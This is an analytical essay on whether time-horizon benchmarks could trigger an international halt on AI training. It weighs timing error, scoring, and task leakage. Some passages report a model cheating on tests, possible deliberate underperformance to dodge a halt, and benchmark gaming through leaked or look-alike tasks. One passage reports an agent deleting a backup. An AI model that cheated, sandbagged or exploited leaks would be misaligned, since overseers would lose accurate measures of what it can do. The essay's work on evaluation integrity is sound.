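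For a halt, it matters most whether difficulty has another flat stretch between a week and a month. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect longer tasks to follow the same straight line, and they sketch a hypothetical curve that bends again beyond a day. On a straight line with a doubling time of 3.6 months, models take a little over seven months to go from a 40-hour horizon to a 167-hour one. If difficulty barely rose between those lengths, models that had just mastered week-long tasks could pass the one-month limit with their next release, leaving governments almost no warning. If difficulty rose unusually steeply, models might stay at two or three weeks for much longer than the trend predicts.

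More human timings alone wouldn't reveal such a bend. The treaty body would need tasks of one, two, three and four weeks, all tried by several generations of models. A single batch of month-long tasks would show whether a model had passed the limit but not how quickly models were approaching it.

Human time also predicts model success less well outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that it was a poor predictor of whether models could complete video-understanding tasks, and a 2026 study that found a similarly weak relationship across a broad range of paid work. On METR's software tasks the relationship is strong, apart from the flat stretch.

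Nguyen and Fithian's analysis also suggests that METR's numbers are a good guide to which model is more able and by how much, even where their translation into hours is wrong. They calculated each model's ability score, α, and rescaled it to fit METR's chart. The scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match), and more closely than the horizons calculated from the bent curve did. Governments could set the limit as an ability score to avoid the translation into hours, but they would still need it to explain why they had chosen that score.

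### How many timings a one-month limit needs

If a month-long task has only one successful timing, the full 2.3-fold error applies to its estimated human duration. That error equals 1.2 doublings, or 4.3 months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling.

Chance error shrinks with the square root of the number of successful timings, so halving it takes four times as many. The table shows this for one task whose timings have a geometric mean of 167 hours, again treating 2.3 as one standard deviation. Each range would contain the true value about two-thirds of the time.

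| Successful timings | Plausible typical time | Progress in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 to 384 hours | 4.3 months |
| 3 | 103 to 270 hours | 2.5 months |
| 10 | 128 to 217 hours | 1.4 months |
| 25 | 141 to 197 hours | 0.9 months |

Measuring one task's length to within a month of progress therefore takes about 20 successes, or 40 attempts if half fail. Each attempt could cost $25,000 in wages, which is too expensive to repeat for every task. But a treaty depends more on the average length of its tasks than on the length of any one. With 20 tasks and three successful timings of each, the body has 60 timings in all. If 60 different people produced them, the chance error in the average is about 11%. That puts the limit between 150 and 186 hours and the halt within about two and a half weeks of the right date.

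Accuracy depends on the number of different people as well as the number of timings. If 15 people did four tasks each, and those who are fast on one task are fast on all of them, the error would be closer to that of 15 timings than 60, and the range would be about 135 to 207 hours. An organizer who struggles to find qualified people will be tempted to reuse the good ones, which would make the estimate less accurate.

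With 60 timings, the human timings are no longer the main source of error. Chance in the model's results on only 20 tasks matters more. For a model exactly at the limit, on the curve that fits METR's data, this chance alone makes its horizon uncertain by a factor of about 1.7. Running the model more often on each task would help little. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases a model either passed all its runs at a task or failed them all, compared with the 60% expected if the runs were independent.

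A body that can pay for only 60 successful timings would do better to time 60 tasks once each than 20 tasks three times. With both kinds of error combined, the larger suite could place the model between about 121 and 230 hours, and the smaller suite between 98 and 284 hours. But the larger suite requires building 40 more tasks, and with only one timing per task, the body can't tell whether a task is faulty or the person who did it was exceptional.

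More timings would not correct an error that all the recruits share. If the recruits as a group are 2.3 times as fast as the engineers the treaty refers to, 6,000 timings would put the limit in the wrong place just as 60 would. A partial remedy is to give every recruit ten one-hour tasks that a large, carefully chosen sample of engineers has already done. For 60 recruits, this adds 600 hours to about 10,000 hours of successful month-long work. If the recruits finish the short tasks in half the usual time, the body can double the lengths it recorded for the long ones. The correction would also work when stronger people do the harder tasks, because it measures each person's speed separately from the task's length. It assumes that people who are twice as fast over an hour are also twice as fast over a month. Testing this would require some ordinary engineers to attempt the month-long tasks,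 and many of them would probably not finish.

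## Whether a month-long test task stands for a month of real work

A model that completed a treaty body's month-long tasks might still be unable to do a month of real work, even if the body knew exactly how long the tasks take people. The tasks would also need to be long for the same reasons real projects are, and the scorer would need to be able to tell good work from bad. Meeting both requirements is difficult because much of what makes real projects hard also makes them hard to score.

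### A long task or a row of short ones

Builders can lengthen a task by adding more of the same work, but METR doesn't count that added length because many people could split the work. A treaty body could check its own suite by asking how quickly a team could finish each task. If 21 engineers could finish a "month-long" task in a day or two, a model that completes it has shown little more than that it can do day-long work reliably.

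Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened tasks deliberately to see where agents break down. They measured a task by the fewest actions a perfect agent would need. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight, however many a clumsy agent uses. One of their methods, breadth extension, joins k independent tasks into one, whose length is

H = H_1 + H_2 + … + H_k + ε

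Breadth extension combines small tasks, each of length H_i, and adds ε, the extra work of switching between them and checking that one hasn't disturbed another. If ε is tiny, a month-long task made this way is a series of short jobs. The other method, depth extension, inserts steps that the agent can't skip, such as another permission check in an operating system.

In more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, planning mistakes and forgotten instructions came to dominate the failures as tasks got longer. A simulated robot that reliably moved one colored cube could fail completely when the task needed three steps in sequence. The models are old by now and the tasks were far shorter than a month, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. Still, the change in the kind of failure is a reason not to treat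 many short successes as equivalent to one long one.

Real projects also involve choosing what to do, which test instructions specify in advance. In its September report on its internal research, OpenAI divided AI research into six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. Between January and August 2026, agents did more in every phase, but high-level planning remained a very small share of their output.

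Feedback on real work can also come late. A programmer can find an error within seconds by running tests, but a researcher may wait weeks to learn that an idea was bad. Companies improve their models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Newsroom America notes that this is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. A suite of tasks with quick feedback therefore tests work that is easier to train models on.

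Real work also depends on other people. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, someone asks an agent for a list of "churned users" without defining the term. The agent assumes it means anyone who hasn't logged in for 30 days, although the organization has its own definition. A new employee would probably have asked a colleague what the term meant.

Mistakes on real projects can also do lasting damage. While moving a database, another agent in the same collection deleted the backup before the transfer had finished, leaving no way to recover the data. In a test, examiners would count this as one failure and reset the system, but in a company it might destroy months of other people's work.

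Whether a 50% success rate is good enough depends on who checks the output. *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a post on the newsletter of the AI critic Gary Marcus, includes the argument that a 50% success rate is transformative when a person reviews the results and keeps the good ones, but a disaster when the results go straight to customers. Commercial use without review would need something like 95% to 99.9%. A halt agreement is mostly about AI research, where a company can review the results, run an agent again and throw away the failures, so 50% is a more sensible level for a halt agreement than for predicting who loses a job. But both the company and the treaty body must be able to recognize a good result.

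### Automatic scorers and expert judges

An automatic scorer is easy to reuse and gives every government the same answer, but it limits the suite to work that a program can check. According to emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, the most important question for a month-long task is whether it has a test oracle, meaning a reliable way to check the answer. If it does, the reviewer expects some model to succeed half the time within five years. Real software work often has no oracle, and people can disagree about what a correct result would be.

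Some evidence suggests that models improve faster on checkable work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a recent acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress on harder-to-verify tasks may not have sped up as much. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a machine-learning test that gives models no external tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. If the pattern holds, models would pass a suite of checkable month-long tasks before they could do a month of open-ended research, and a halt based on the suite would come early. A government would consider that timing right if it expected checkable engineering to be enough for runaway AI research.

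Scoring programs also pass work that people would reject. The emptysqua.re review cites a METR follow-up to SWE-bench in which about half of the AI-written repairs that passed the automatic tests would not have satisfied the projects' maintainers. If the same were true of a treaty's 20 month-long tasks, a model that passed 12 would have done about six to a maintainer's satisfaction. It would trigger a halt if programs scored the tasks but fall well short of the threshold if maintainers did.

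Expert judges can assess work that no program can, but they are slow. If a judge needs two days to read a month's work properly, then judging 20 tasks, with six runs per task and three judges per run, would take 5,760 hours for each model and cost $864,000 at $150 an hour. Thirty judges would need almost five weeks, during which horizons would grow by about a quarter at the recent pace. The body would also have to judge the human baselines, though only once.

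Judges disagree as well. Researchers often measure this with kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. When Wang and colleagues had people label the reasons for failure in 40 agent runs, κ between the labelers was 0.61, which the paper describes as strong agreement. Suppose two judges had the same κ when deciding whether work passed or failed, and each passed half of it. They would agree on about 80% of the work, compared with 50% by chance. On 20 tasks they would disagree on about four, and those four could easily decide whether the model had solved more than half.

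An AI judge agreed with the human labels (κ = 0.84) more closely than the people agreed with each other. Using an AI judge would be fast and cheap, but some company would have trained it, and it might share the blind spots of the model it was judging.

Experts' standards can also change while they work. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, describes a three-year study in which 16 philosophers assessed anonymized philosophical answers and talked to researchers about AI. As they came to recognize AI's formal competence, they "sharpened the boundaries" around what they regarded as genuinely philosophical thinking. The study is small, and the philosophers may have noticed real weaknesses. Under a treaty, though, judges who raised the pass mark each time models improved might never declare that a model had reached it. The body could check for this by mixing old attempts,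 unlabeled, in with new ones and seeing whether the judges fail work they passed a year earlier.

METR's November 2026 update includes tasks that require judgment. In one, Kinniment and colleagues asked models to score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people. This is a clever way around the problem with judges. If the models had written the arguments, experts would have had to read every answer. When models do the scoring, a program can presumably compare their scores with reference scores from people, and METR can reuse those reference scores for each new model.

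The result is suggestive, but Newsroom America doesn't report the size of the gap or how many people took part. Judging an argument is also only a small part of a month's research, and probably takes minutes or hours. A researcher must be able to tell a promising idea from a bad one, but must also act on that choice and deal with the consequences for weeks. The comparison also depends on the reference scores. If experts disagree about which arguments are good, a model could lose marks for a reasonable minority view.

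These tasks also do not yet give governments a trend to extrapolate. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, although models have become better at designing evaluations over the past year. Nguyen and Fithian suggest reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially as benchmarks add longer tasks. Such a plot could show treaty members whether models fail judgment tasks more often than the hours people need for those tasks would predict. If they do, a single horizon calculated from both kinds of task would depend on the share of each kind the organizers included.

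### Agents on real research

A more direct check is to give agents real projects and have people who know the subject judge the results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

The answers weren't public, so a model couldn't have memorized them, and the authors knew the questions as well as anyone. But there were only two cases. Authors may judge someone else's answer to their own question harshly, and a rejection doesn't show how far the agents were from an acceptable paper. Still, an automatic scorer that checked only whether the code ran would probably have given the same work a much higher score.

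The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report by OpenAI and academic partners on eight cases in which agents worked on aging research programs. The agents could update the programs and make them faster, but much of the work shifted from writing code to verifying the results. OpenAI sells such agents, so its admission that they need this much checking deserves some weight.

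The largest body of evidence comes from jobs that OpenAI's own researchers gave to agents. For its September report, the company used an AI classifier to estimate how long each job would take a person and to decide whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out jobs with uncertain outcomes, which are likely to include many of the open-ended ones, so even these figures from real work overrepresent jobs with a checkable result.

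In November, OpenAI reported that success rates had risen between March and October from 23% to 46% on jobs of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on jobs of four to eight hours. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour jobs had needed at least one human intervention.

The averages don't show the large differences between kinds of work. The table's figures come from the November report, some directly and some through TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

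| Kind of work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing software to run and serve models | 25% |

A month-long project has several stages. Suppose an agent has to build some infrastructure, launch a training run, monitor it and analyze the results, with independent success rates of 43%, 35%, 79% and 58%. It would complete all four stages about 7% of the time. If a person did the first two, the agent would complete the other two about 46% of the time. A little human help at the right stages can therefore make a model far more useful than its unaided success rate suggests, and a test that allows no help can't measure this.

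The figures also depend on which tasks researchers delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in this choice. The rates would rise with no change in the models if researchers learned to avoid delegating tasks at which agents fail, and they would understate progress if researchers gave better models harder tasks.

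People still supply most of the direction. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company released on the day of the November report, some of the people who worked on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said their idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. A suite in which the examiners state the goal would not measure how agents are slowly starting to choose what to do.

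### Do benchmarks overstate what models can do?

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, thinks test tasks greatly overstate the length of real jobs that models can do. Test makers need tasks that a program can mark as a success or a failure, he argues, so they select clear-cut work and leave out the mess of real jobs, even in computer science. He finds that models succeed 80% of the time on real jobs of about nine minutes at Google and, after adjustment, about 16 minutes at OpenAI.

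Estimates based on METR's tests are 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's. Experts' greater speed might account for a factor of ten, which leaves a factor of three or four. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, so the gap is widening.

But whether it is widening depends on the success rate. We can make a rough calculation by applying METR's formula to OpenAI's two length bands, using the geometric midpoint of each (2.8 and 5.7 hours) as the typical length.

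| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length at which agents succeed 50% of the time | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Length at which agents succeed 80% of the time | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than in METR's tests, while the 80% horizon barely moved. Agents got much better at long jobs without becoming reliable on short ones. Two bands are too few to determine a curve precisely, and the 80% horizons are much shorter than any job in either band. Still, the calculation suggests that Naam's complaint about slow progress is stronger for reliable work than for work that succeeds half the time. The proposed triggers use the 50% level.

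The level of the horizon is a bigger problem for a treaty than its growth. Starting from 2.2 hours, agents would need about six doublings to reach 167 hours, which would take until around May 2029 at five months per doubling. The second-hand reports on METR's new tests imply that agents would get there around April 2027. These dates for a halt are two years apart, which is too large a difference for governments to use whichever measure they prefer.

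Critics of Naam's reading can reply that success in today's workflows understates ability. Newsroom America notes that people disagree about how to interpret the gap, and there are several reasons to think it exaggerates the difference. One is that the hours may not be comparable. METR's staff, working on their own code, were five to 18 times faster than its contractors. If OpenAI's classifier estimates hours for a researcher who already knows the code, a task that takes METR's newcomers 40 hours would take that researcher two to eight. The difference in units could then explain the whole gap at the 50% level. By the same conversion, a newcomer's month is between 9 and 33 hours on OpenAI's scale, which agents would reach between the summer of 2027 and the middle of 2028.

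How people work with agents also affects the results. A researcher working alongside an agent will often correct it early because that is quicker than waiting to see whether it recovers. OpenAI's November figures count success without human help, so a job the agent would have finished alone might not count if the researcher stepped in. People also write short, vague requests because they expect to follow up, whereas METR's instructions are meant to be complete. Few researchers would leave an agent unsupervised on a month of work, so there is almost no workplace evidence about month-long jobs.

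OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents valuable despite the low rates. Infobae reports that in an internal poll, 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The respondents work for the company that makes the model, and the poll recorded only their opinions. METR's study of Anthropic is more important evidence. Naam reports that METR judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration there by October 2026, though the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster spending and other inputs could explain much of it. If METR is right, agents can speed up AI research a great deal while still needing people for much of the work. A government that waited for agents to complete month-long research projects alone could then miss the acceleration it wanted to prevent.

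Companies' internal figures couldn't serve as the trigger, because a company that wanted to keep training could lower its figures by giving its agents harder jobs or using a stricter classifier. A treaty body could instead check its suite against real projects. It might commission ten unpublished research projects a year, as Kirgis and colleagues did with two, and have several specialists judge the results without knowing whether people or agents produced them. If models passed half of the suite's month-long tasks but only one of the ten projects, the parties would have reason to reconsider what the limit meant.

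### One model, three horizons

In June 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated in some test runs. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

For the same model on the same tasks, the lowest reading is below a 40-hour working week, the middle one is between a week and a month, and the highest is well past a month. The highest is about 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or more than 16 months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. A government that opposed a halt could quote the lowest reading and one that wanted a halt could quote the highest, and neither would be misreporting the results.

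Part of the spread comes from the suite, since the two higher figures are well beyond the length of its longest tasks. Longer tasks would reduce the spread but not remove it, because the result would still depend on how examiners score cheating. Suppose a model tries 20 month-long tasks once each, completes nine honestly, cheats on three and fails eight. Its success rate is 45% if cheating counts as failure, 53% if the examiners drop the three runs, and 60% if they accept them. A treaty that halted training when a model solved more than half the tasks would do so under the second and third rules but not the first.

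How to score cheating depends partly on what the test is for. Counting it as failure is closest to real work, since a month of research with faked results is worthless. But a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so a body that counts every such run as a failure could clear a model that is past the limit. Leaving out runs with cheating assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, which is doubtful because a model may be more likely to cheat when it can't find an honest solution.

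A better remedy is for the examiners to close the loophole, run the task again and count only the model's new attempts. These would take days for a month-long task, and the old human times would remain valid if the fix didn't change what people have to do. If the model found another loophole, the examiners would have to repeat the process, so the treaty would need a limit on repeats and a default result once that limit was reached.

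Someone must also decide which runs involved cheating. Obvious cases are easy, but on an open-ended task it can be unclear whether a shortcut is cheating or a good idea. For example, an engineer can legitimately save time by running only a tenth of a simulation's steps if the rest are unnecessary, but not by skipping needed steps because the scorer doesn't check them. METR's staff read the runs and make this judgment. An automatic scorer therefore still depends on expert judges, and at the top of the scale their decisions about a handful of runs can determine whether a model falls above or below the limit.

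## Keeping test tasks out of training data

Examiners who read a model's runs can often tell when it has cheated, but they have more trouble telling when the task was in its training data, because an attempt helped by memory can look like an ordinary good one. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text and code from the web, and sometimes on what people type into their products, so a test task can end up in the training data by accident.

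### How a long task leaks

Builders adapt some test tasks from problems that are already public. Each HCAST task therefore carries one of four labels, which the forum post *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* explains. "Fully private" means that only METR has seen and used the task. The other labels cover tasks whose problem is online without its solution, tasks whose solution is online too, and tasks whose public solution looks especially easy for a model to memorize.

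The post's writer had contributed one task, which METR labeled fully private. METR couldn't have known whether the writer had reused the task's ideas elsewhere, or whether a stranger had then posted a short summary of the solution. The writer says neither happened, but was uneasy about how much METR took on trust.

A treaty body would also have to publish some example tasks, so that companies and legislatures could see what the test involves. METR published RE-Bench's research problems but compressed the solutions into zip files, so that programs collecting text from the web wouldn't read them. It asks people not to train on the problems and to report any unzipped copies they find. These steps prevent accidental training on the solutions, but anyone who wants the solutions can unzip the files.

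Tasks can also leak into training data through the people who build and attempt them. When METR invited outsiders to write tasks of two to 20 hours or more, it told them in *Bounty diverse hard tasks for LLM agents* to keep instructions and solutions off the public web, turn off ChatGPT's history and stop coding assistants from training on their work. A month-long task needs a builder, someone to do the dry run and perhaps six people to be timed, so at least eight people would know each one well. A person who has been stuck for three weeks is probably more tempted to ask a chatbot for help than one who will finish the same day.

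Testing a model can also leak the tasks. Companies run their best models on their own servers, so examiners have to send the instructions there, and a successful run contains a complete solution. If a treaty body tested ten models a year, with six runs at each of 20 tasks, companies' servers would process 1,200 runs a year. Even if a provider promises to keep no data, as METR requires for its private tasks, an outside examiner has no easy way to check that the data was deleted.

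Agents with internet access can send parts of a task to search engines and other websites, or find a published solution while they work. Examiners could cut off the internet, but that would make the task less like real work, since engineers look things up all the time. Some of METR's tasks depend on outside websites, and the post *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* notes that these sites change, so a task may now be harder or easier than when people were timed on it.

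Finally, a developer can train a model on tasks that resemble the test tasks without copying them. *How to game the METR plot*, the post that counted only 14 METR tasks of one to four hours, shows how little work this would take. The HCAST paper describes every task in an appendix, and most of those in this range are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering. A company could write similar tasks or buy them from a data vendor. The post doesn't accuse anyone of doing this to raise a time horizon, since companies have commercial reasons to train models in the same skills.

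Avoiding a subject in training can lower a model's measured time horizon too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of METR's one- to two-hour tasks, but its horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed every task of two to four hours. There were only six of those, mostly cybersecurity contests, and one post about the result suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training the model for such work. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) later added 73 tasks, so one company's choice of training material probably affects the measurement less now.

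It is unclear how much training on look-alike tasks has affected METR's results. METR has speculated that models do better on MirrorCode than on its own suite partly because companies already train on similar tasks. *Exploring the capabilities spike* looked for such effects by having GPT-5.4 rate METR's longer tasks on about 25 properties, including closeness to ordinary training material, and then checking whether four recent models did better on tasks with these properties than their time-horizon curves predicted. It found almost no sign that they did. The post still treats closeness to training as important and attributes the null result mostly to the method and the narrow range of tasks, so the result is weak evidence either way.

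Training on tasks that resemble the test tasks should not always count against a result. If practice on month-long projects made a model better at month-long projects in general, a halt would be justified. The result is misleading only if the improvement is limited to projects like those in the test.

### Why a leak matters more in a suite of twenty

A model with a horizon of half a working month, about 84 hours, would solve about 36% of month-long tasks on the curve that fits METR's data. The table assumes that a treaty halts training when a model solves more than half of 20 month-long tasks, and that this model always solves a leaked task.

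| Leaked tasks | Average number solved | Horizon the examiners would calculate | Chance of a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | 84 hours | 6% |
| 2 | 8.4 | 115 hours | 15% |
| 4 | 9.7 | 155 hours | 33% |

Four leaked tasks nearly double the measured horizon, an increase equal to about three months of progress at the recent pace. In a suite of 2,000 tasks, the same leak would change the measured horizon by less than 1%.

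Leaked long tasks are also expensive to replace. Timing three people on an average HCAST task costs about $1,200 in wages at $150 an hour. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* puts the cost of two baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks at more than $1 million, or at least $20,000 per task. By the earlier estimates for a month-long suite, one new month-long task would cost about $250,000 and take five months to build, check and time. Models' horizons would grow more than two and a half times in those five months.

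How much a leak helps depends on why the task takes so long. Contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun spent most of their time on ideas that failed. For a model that has read a two-line summary of the idea that worked, a research task that takes people a month might become the equivalent of a few days' work. Rebuilding a 60,000-line program is still a lot of work for a model that has seen the original, which may be why Epoch AI found that memorization didn't dominate the MirrorCode results. Tasks that resemble research are therefore the most vulnerable to a leak, and they are also closest to the work that a halt is meant to prevent.

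### Two cases

The clearest evidence of contamination comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to open-source software that OpenAI assembled in August 2024. Companies used it for a year and a half to show how well their models could program. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting scores on it, and advised other developers to do the same.

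The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts each. At least 59.4% of these problems had serious faults in their tests or instructions. For example, one test failed any solution that didn't contain a function with a particular name, which the instructions never mentioned. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that had never seen the answers could hardly score more than about 84%.

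GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called edit_only that the instructions didn't ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced the setting, a fact it could have learned only from training. The 31 problems make up 6.2 percentage points of the total score, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months.

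OpenAI then looked for contamination more systematically. It gave GPT-5 the text of each problem, the original human repair and the tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce anything they had memorized, while another AI model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three models being tested reproduced the human repair or the exact wording of the problem in some cases. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identification number.

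These findings are credible partly because they reflect badly on OpenAI's own model. They don't show how many of the 500 problems had leaked, and the 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3. But the problems came from 12 popular open-source projects, which many AI developers use as training data. A treaty body that built month-long tasks from well-known software would run the same risk of leaks.

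FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024, raised a different worry. OpenAI had paid for the problems, and the public learned this only around the time OpenAI announced a record score for o3. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could read the problems and most of the solutions. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding publicly. Epoch AI could have told the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was funding the work, but many of them didn't know.

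*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* quotes a reply from Epoch AI acknowledging that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the FrontierMath problems. OpenAI said it hadn't used them in developing o3, and nothing in these accounts shows otherwise, but outsiders had to trust the company whose model had set the record. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI conceded that Epoch should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership.

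Epoch AI's remedy was a holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. The forum user bruce pointed out in *bruce's Shortform* that the set wasn't finished when Epoch AI cited it as a safeguard. OpenAI would also own these problems and see their statements.

The treaty body would have to hide the tasks themselves as well as the answers. A developer that has the statement of a month-long programming task can hire an engineer to solve it for about $25,000 and train on the result, whereas a research-level mathematics problem would require a rare expert. Solutions to all 20 tasks would cost about $500,000, a trivial sum for a company facing a halt or trying to impress investors.

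### Who gains from a leak

High scores help companies sell their models today, so companies have little commercial reason to search their training data for test tasks. Leaving the tasks in tends to make progress look faster than it is. Witkin argues that it also raises scores unevenly, because models gain only on the tasks whose answers they have seen. The HCAST contributor adds that later models can have more of the tasks in their training data than earlier ones, which would make METR's trend too steep.

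If a high score triggered a halt to a company's training, test tasks that got into the training data by accident could stop a company whose model can't do a month of work. That risk would give companies a strong reason to remove test tasks from their data, which is one advantage of a trigger. After a halt, a company would also have a reason to claim that some of the tasks had leaked, especially if a claim alone suspended the halt. Only the company can easily search its own training data, so the treaty would need a rule about who has to prove a leak and by when.

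Other parties could also benefit from a leak. An opponent of a halt could publish the tasks, which would make the suite useless for the five months it takes to build new ones. Someone who wanted a halt could post solutions where a rival's data collectors would find them.

Leaks matter even if nobody trains on the solutions. Knowing the tasks makes it easier for a developer to recognize the test and make its model do badly on it. The developer has a reason to, because a low score could let it build a more capable successor to a model that is already past the limit. Because leaked tasks can push a score up or down, the treaty body couldn't correct for leaks by subtracting a fixed amount.

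METR has some experience checking whether models deliberately underperform. Its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning and having OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist" about the model and the test. METR concluded that the model was unlikely to be holding back strategically, but said the approach would need considerable work as models improved. Under a halt agreement, the company filling in the checklist would have billions of dollars at stake, so the body would need to verify the answers itself.

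### Defenses and their limits

Keeping tasks private is the most obvious defense, but it doesn't protect a task based on a problem that somebody else has already published. Only a task written after a model's training data was collected is certain to be new to it. The HCAST contributor wrote the task in April 2024, for example, so earlier models can't have seen it. Building month-long tasks and timing people on them takes too long for every model to get a new set. The body could build the tasks in advance, test the model and only then pay people to do them, leaving less time for a task to leak, but the decision about a halt would have to wait at least a month for the human times.

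Comparing scores on public and private tasks can reveal contamination if there are enough of both. When the HCAST contributor recalculated METR's trend using only fully private HCAST tasks, the projected date for models to reach a one-month horizon moved to mid-2039. METR staff replied that this removed all the tasks lasting a few seconds, which METR had written and never published, and that the older models' horizons couldn't be calculated without them. With those tasks restored, the date was mid-2030, about half a year later than with the full suite. One METR researcher got a doubling time of roughly eight months from a similar check, close to the original paper's seven.

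This is reassuring about METR's trend, but the test was weak. Only 32 of the 170 tasks were fully private HCAST tasks. Error ranges grow roughly with the square root of the reduction in tasks, so using only those 32 makes them about 2.3 times wider. Dropping the older models makes the range for the trend about three times wider again, or roughly seven times in all. Using only those tasks and recent models, the METR researcher found an 80% range for the arrival of one-month AI that ran from early 2026 to mid-2047. The researcher doubted that the time-horizon measure works at all with so few tasks.

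A month-long suite would be smaller still. Suppose that ten of its tasks are public and ten are private, and that a model solves eight of the public ones and five of the private ones. If nothing had leaked and both groups were equally hard, chance would produce a gap at least that large in favor of the public tasks about one time in eight. The body could treat such a gap as a reason to investigate, but not as proof of a leak. A model that did much worse on tasks its developer was likely to know would also deserve a closer look, since its score might understate its ability.

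Rotating task sets limits how many tasks one leak can spoil. The body could build three sets of 20, use one at a time and keep one that no model has seen. After a disputed result, it could repeat the test on the unused set, which would largely settle whether leaked answers had produced the score. Three sets would cost about $15 million at the earlier estimate of $5 million each. METR does something similar on a small scale. It adjusts its agent software on a development set before running the larger test set, so staff don't tune the software to the test tasks.

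Contracts can ban training on the tasks. A written ban with penalties would be better than the verbal one for FrontierMath, but it would be hard to enforce without access to the company's training data. A ban on copying the tasks would also still allow training on close imitations of them, while a wider ban on training for "similar" work would forbid much of the training that makes a coding model useful.

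Builders can also put a marker string, a long random sequence that appears nowhere else, in every file of a task. Developers can then delete any document containing it before training, and a model that can reproduce the string has almost certainly seen the file. OpenAI recommends strict filtering of such strings, along with password protection for published tasks. But the string is lost when someone retypes the problem or summarizes the solution in a forum comment, and filtering works only if developers cooperate.

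Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified exposed a leak when GPT-5.2 supplied a detail that it couldn't have worked out from the instructions. A treaty body could add a similar check by deliberately including a few tasks with a hidden requirement that nobody could guess, and leaving them out of the score. A pass on one would be strong evidence of a leak. These tasks would be fairly cheap because nobody would need to be timed on them. They would detect a leak only if it included the hidden requirement, so the body would have to store them with the real tasks and give them to the same contractors.

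## Making secret tasks credible to rival states

A treaty body that keeps its tasks secret from developers also keeps them secret from the governments that must act on the results. The tasks must stay secret because a tested party that saw them in advance could train its model to pass or fail them. The testers also can't have a copy of the model, because that would give a rival state a system the developer spent billions to build. Yet every state has to believe that the tasks are fair, that they take people about a month, and that no developer has seen them.

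Meeting one of these demands makes the others harder to meet. A government that reads the tasks can judge whether they are fair, but other governments will then distrust any test of its own companies' models. Governments could be sure which model they were testing if they received a copy of it, but no company would give its model to a rival state. Methods from cryptography and arms control can reduce how much each side has to trust the others.

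### What a state gains from a bad task

The state with the strongest models usually has the most to lose from a halt, so it might supply tasks that take far longer than labeled. A state that is behind may prefer an early halt, before AI speeds up the leader's research, so it could supply tasks that are too easy for their labels.

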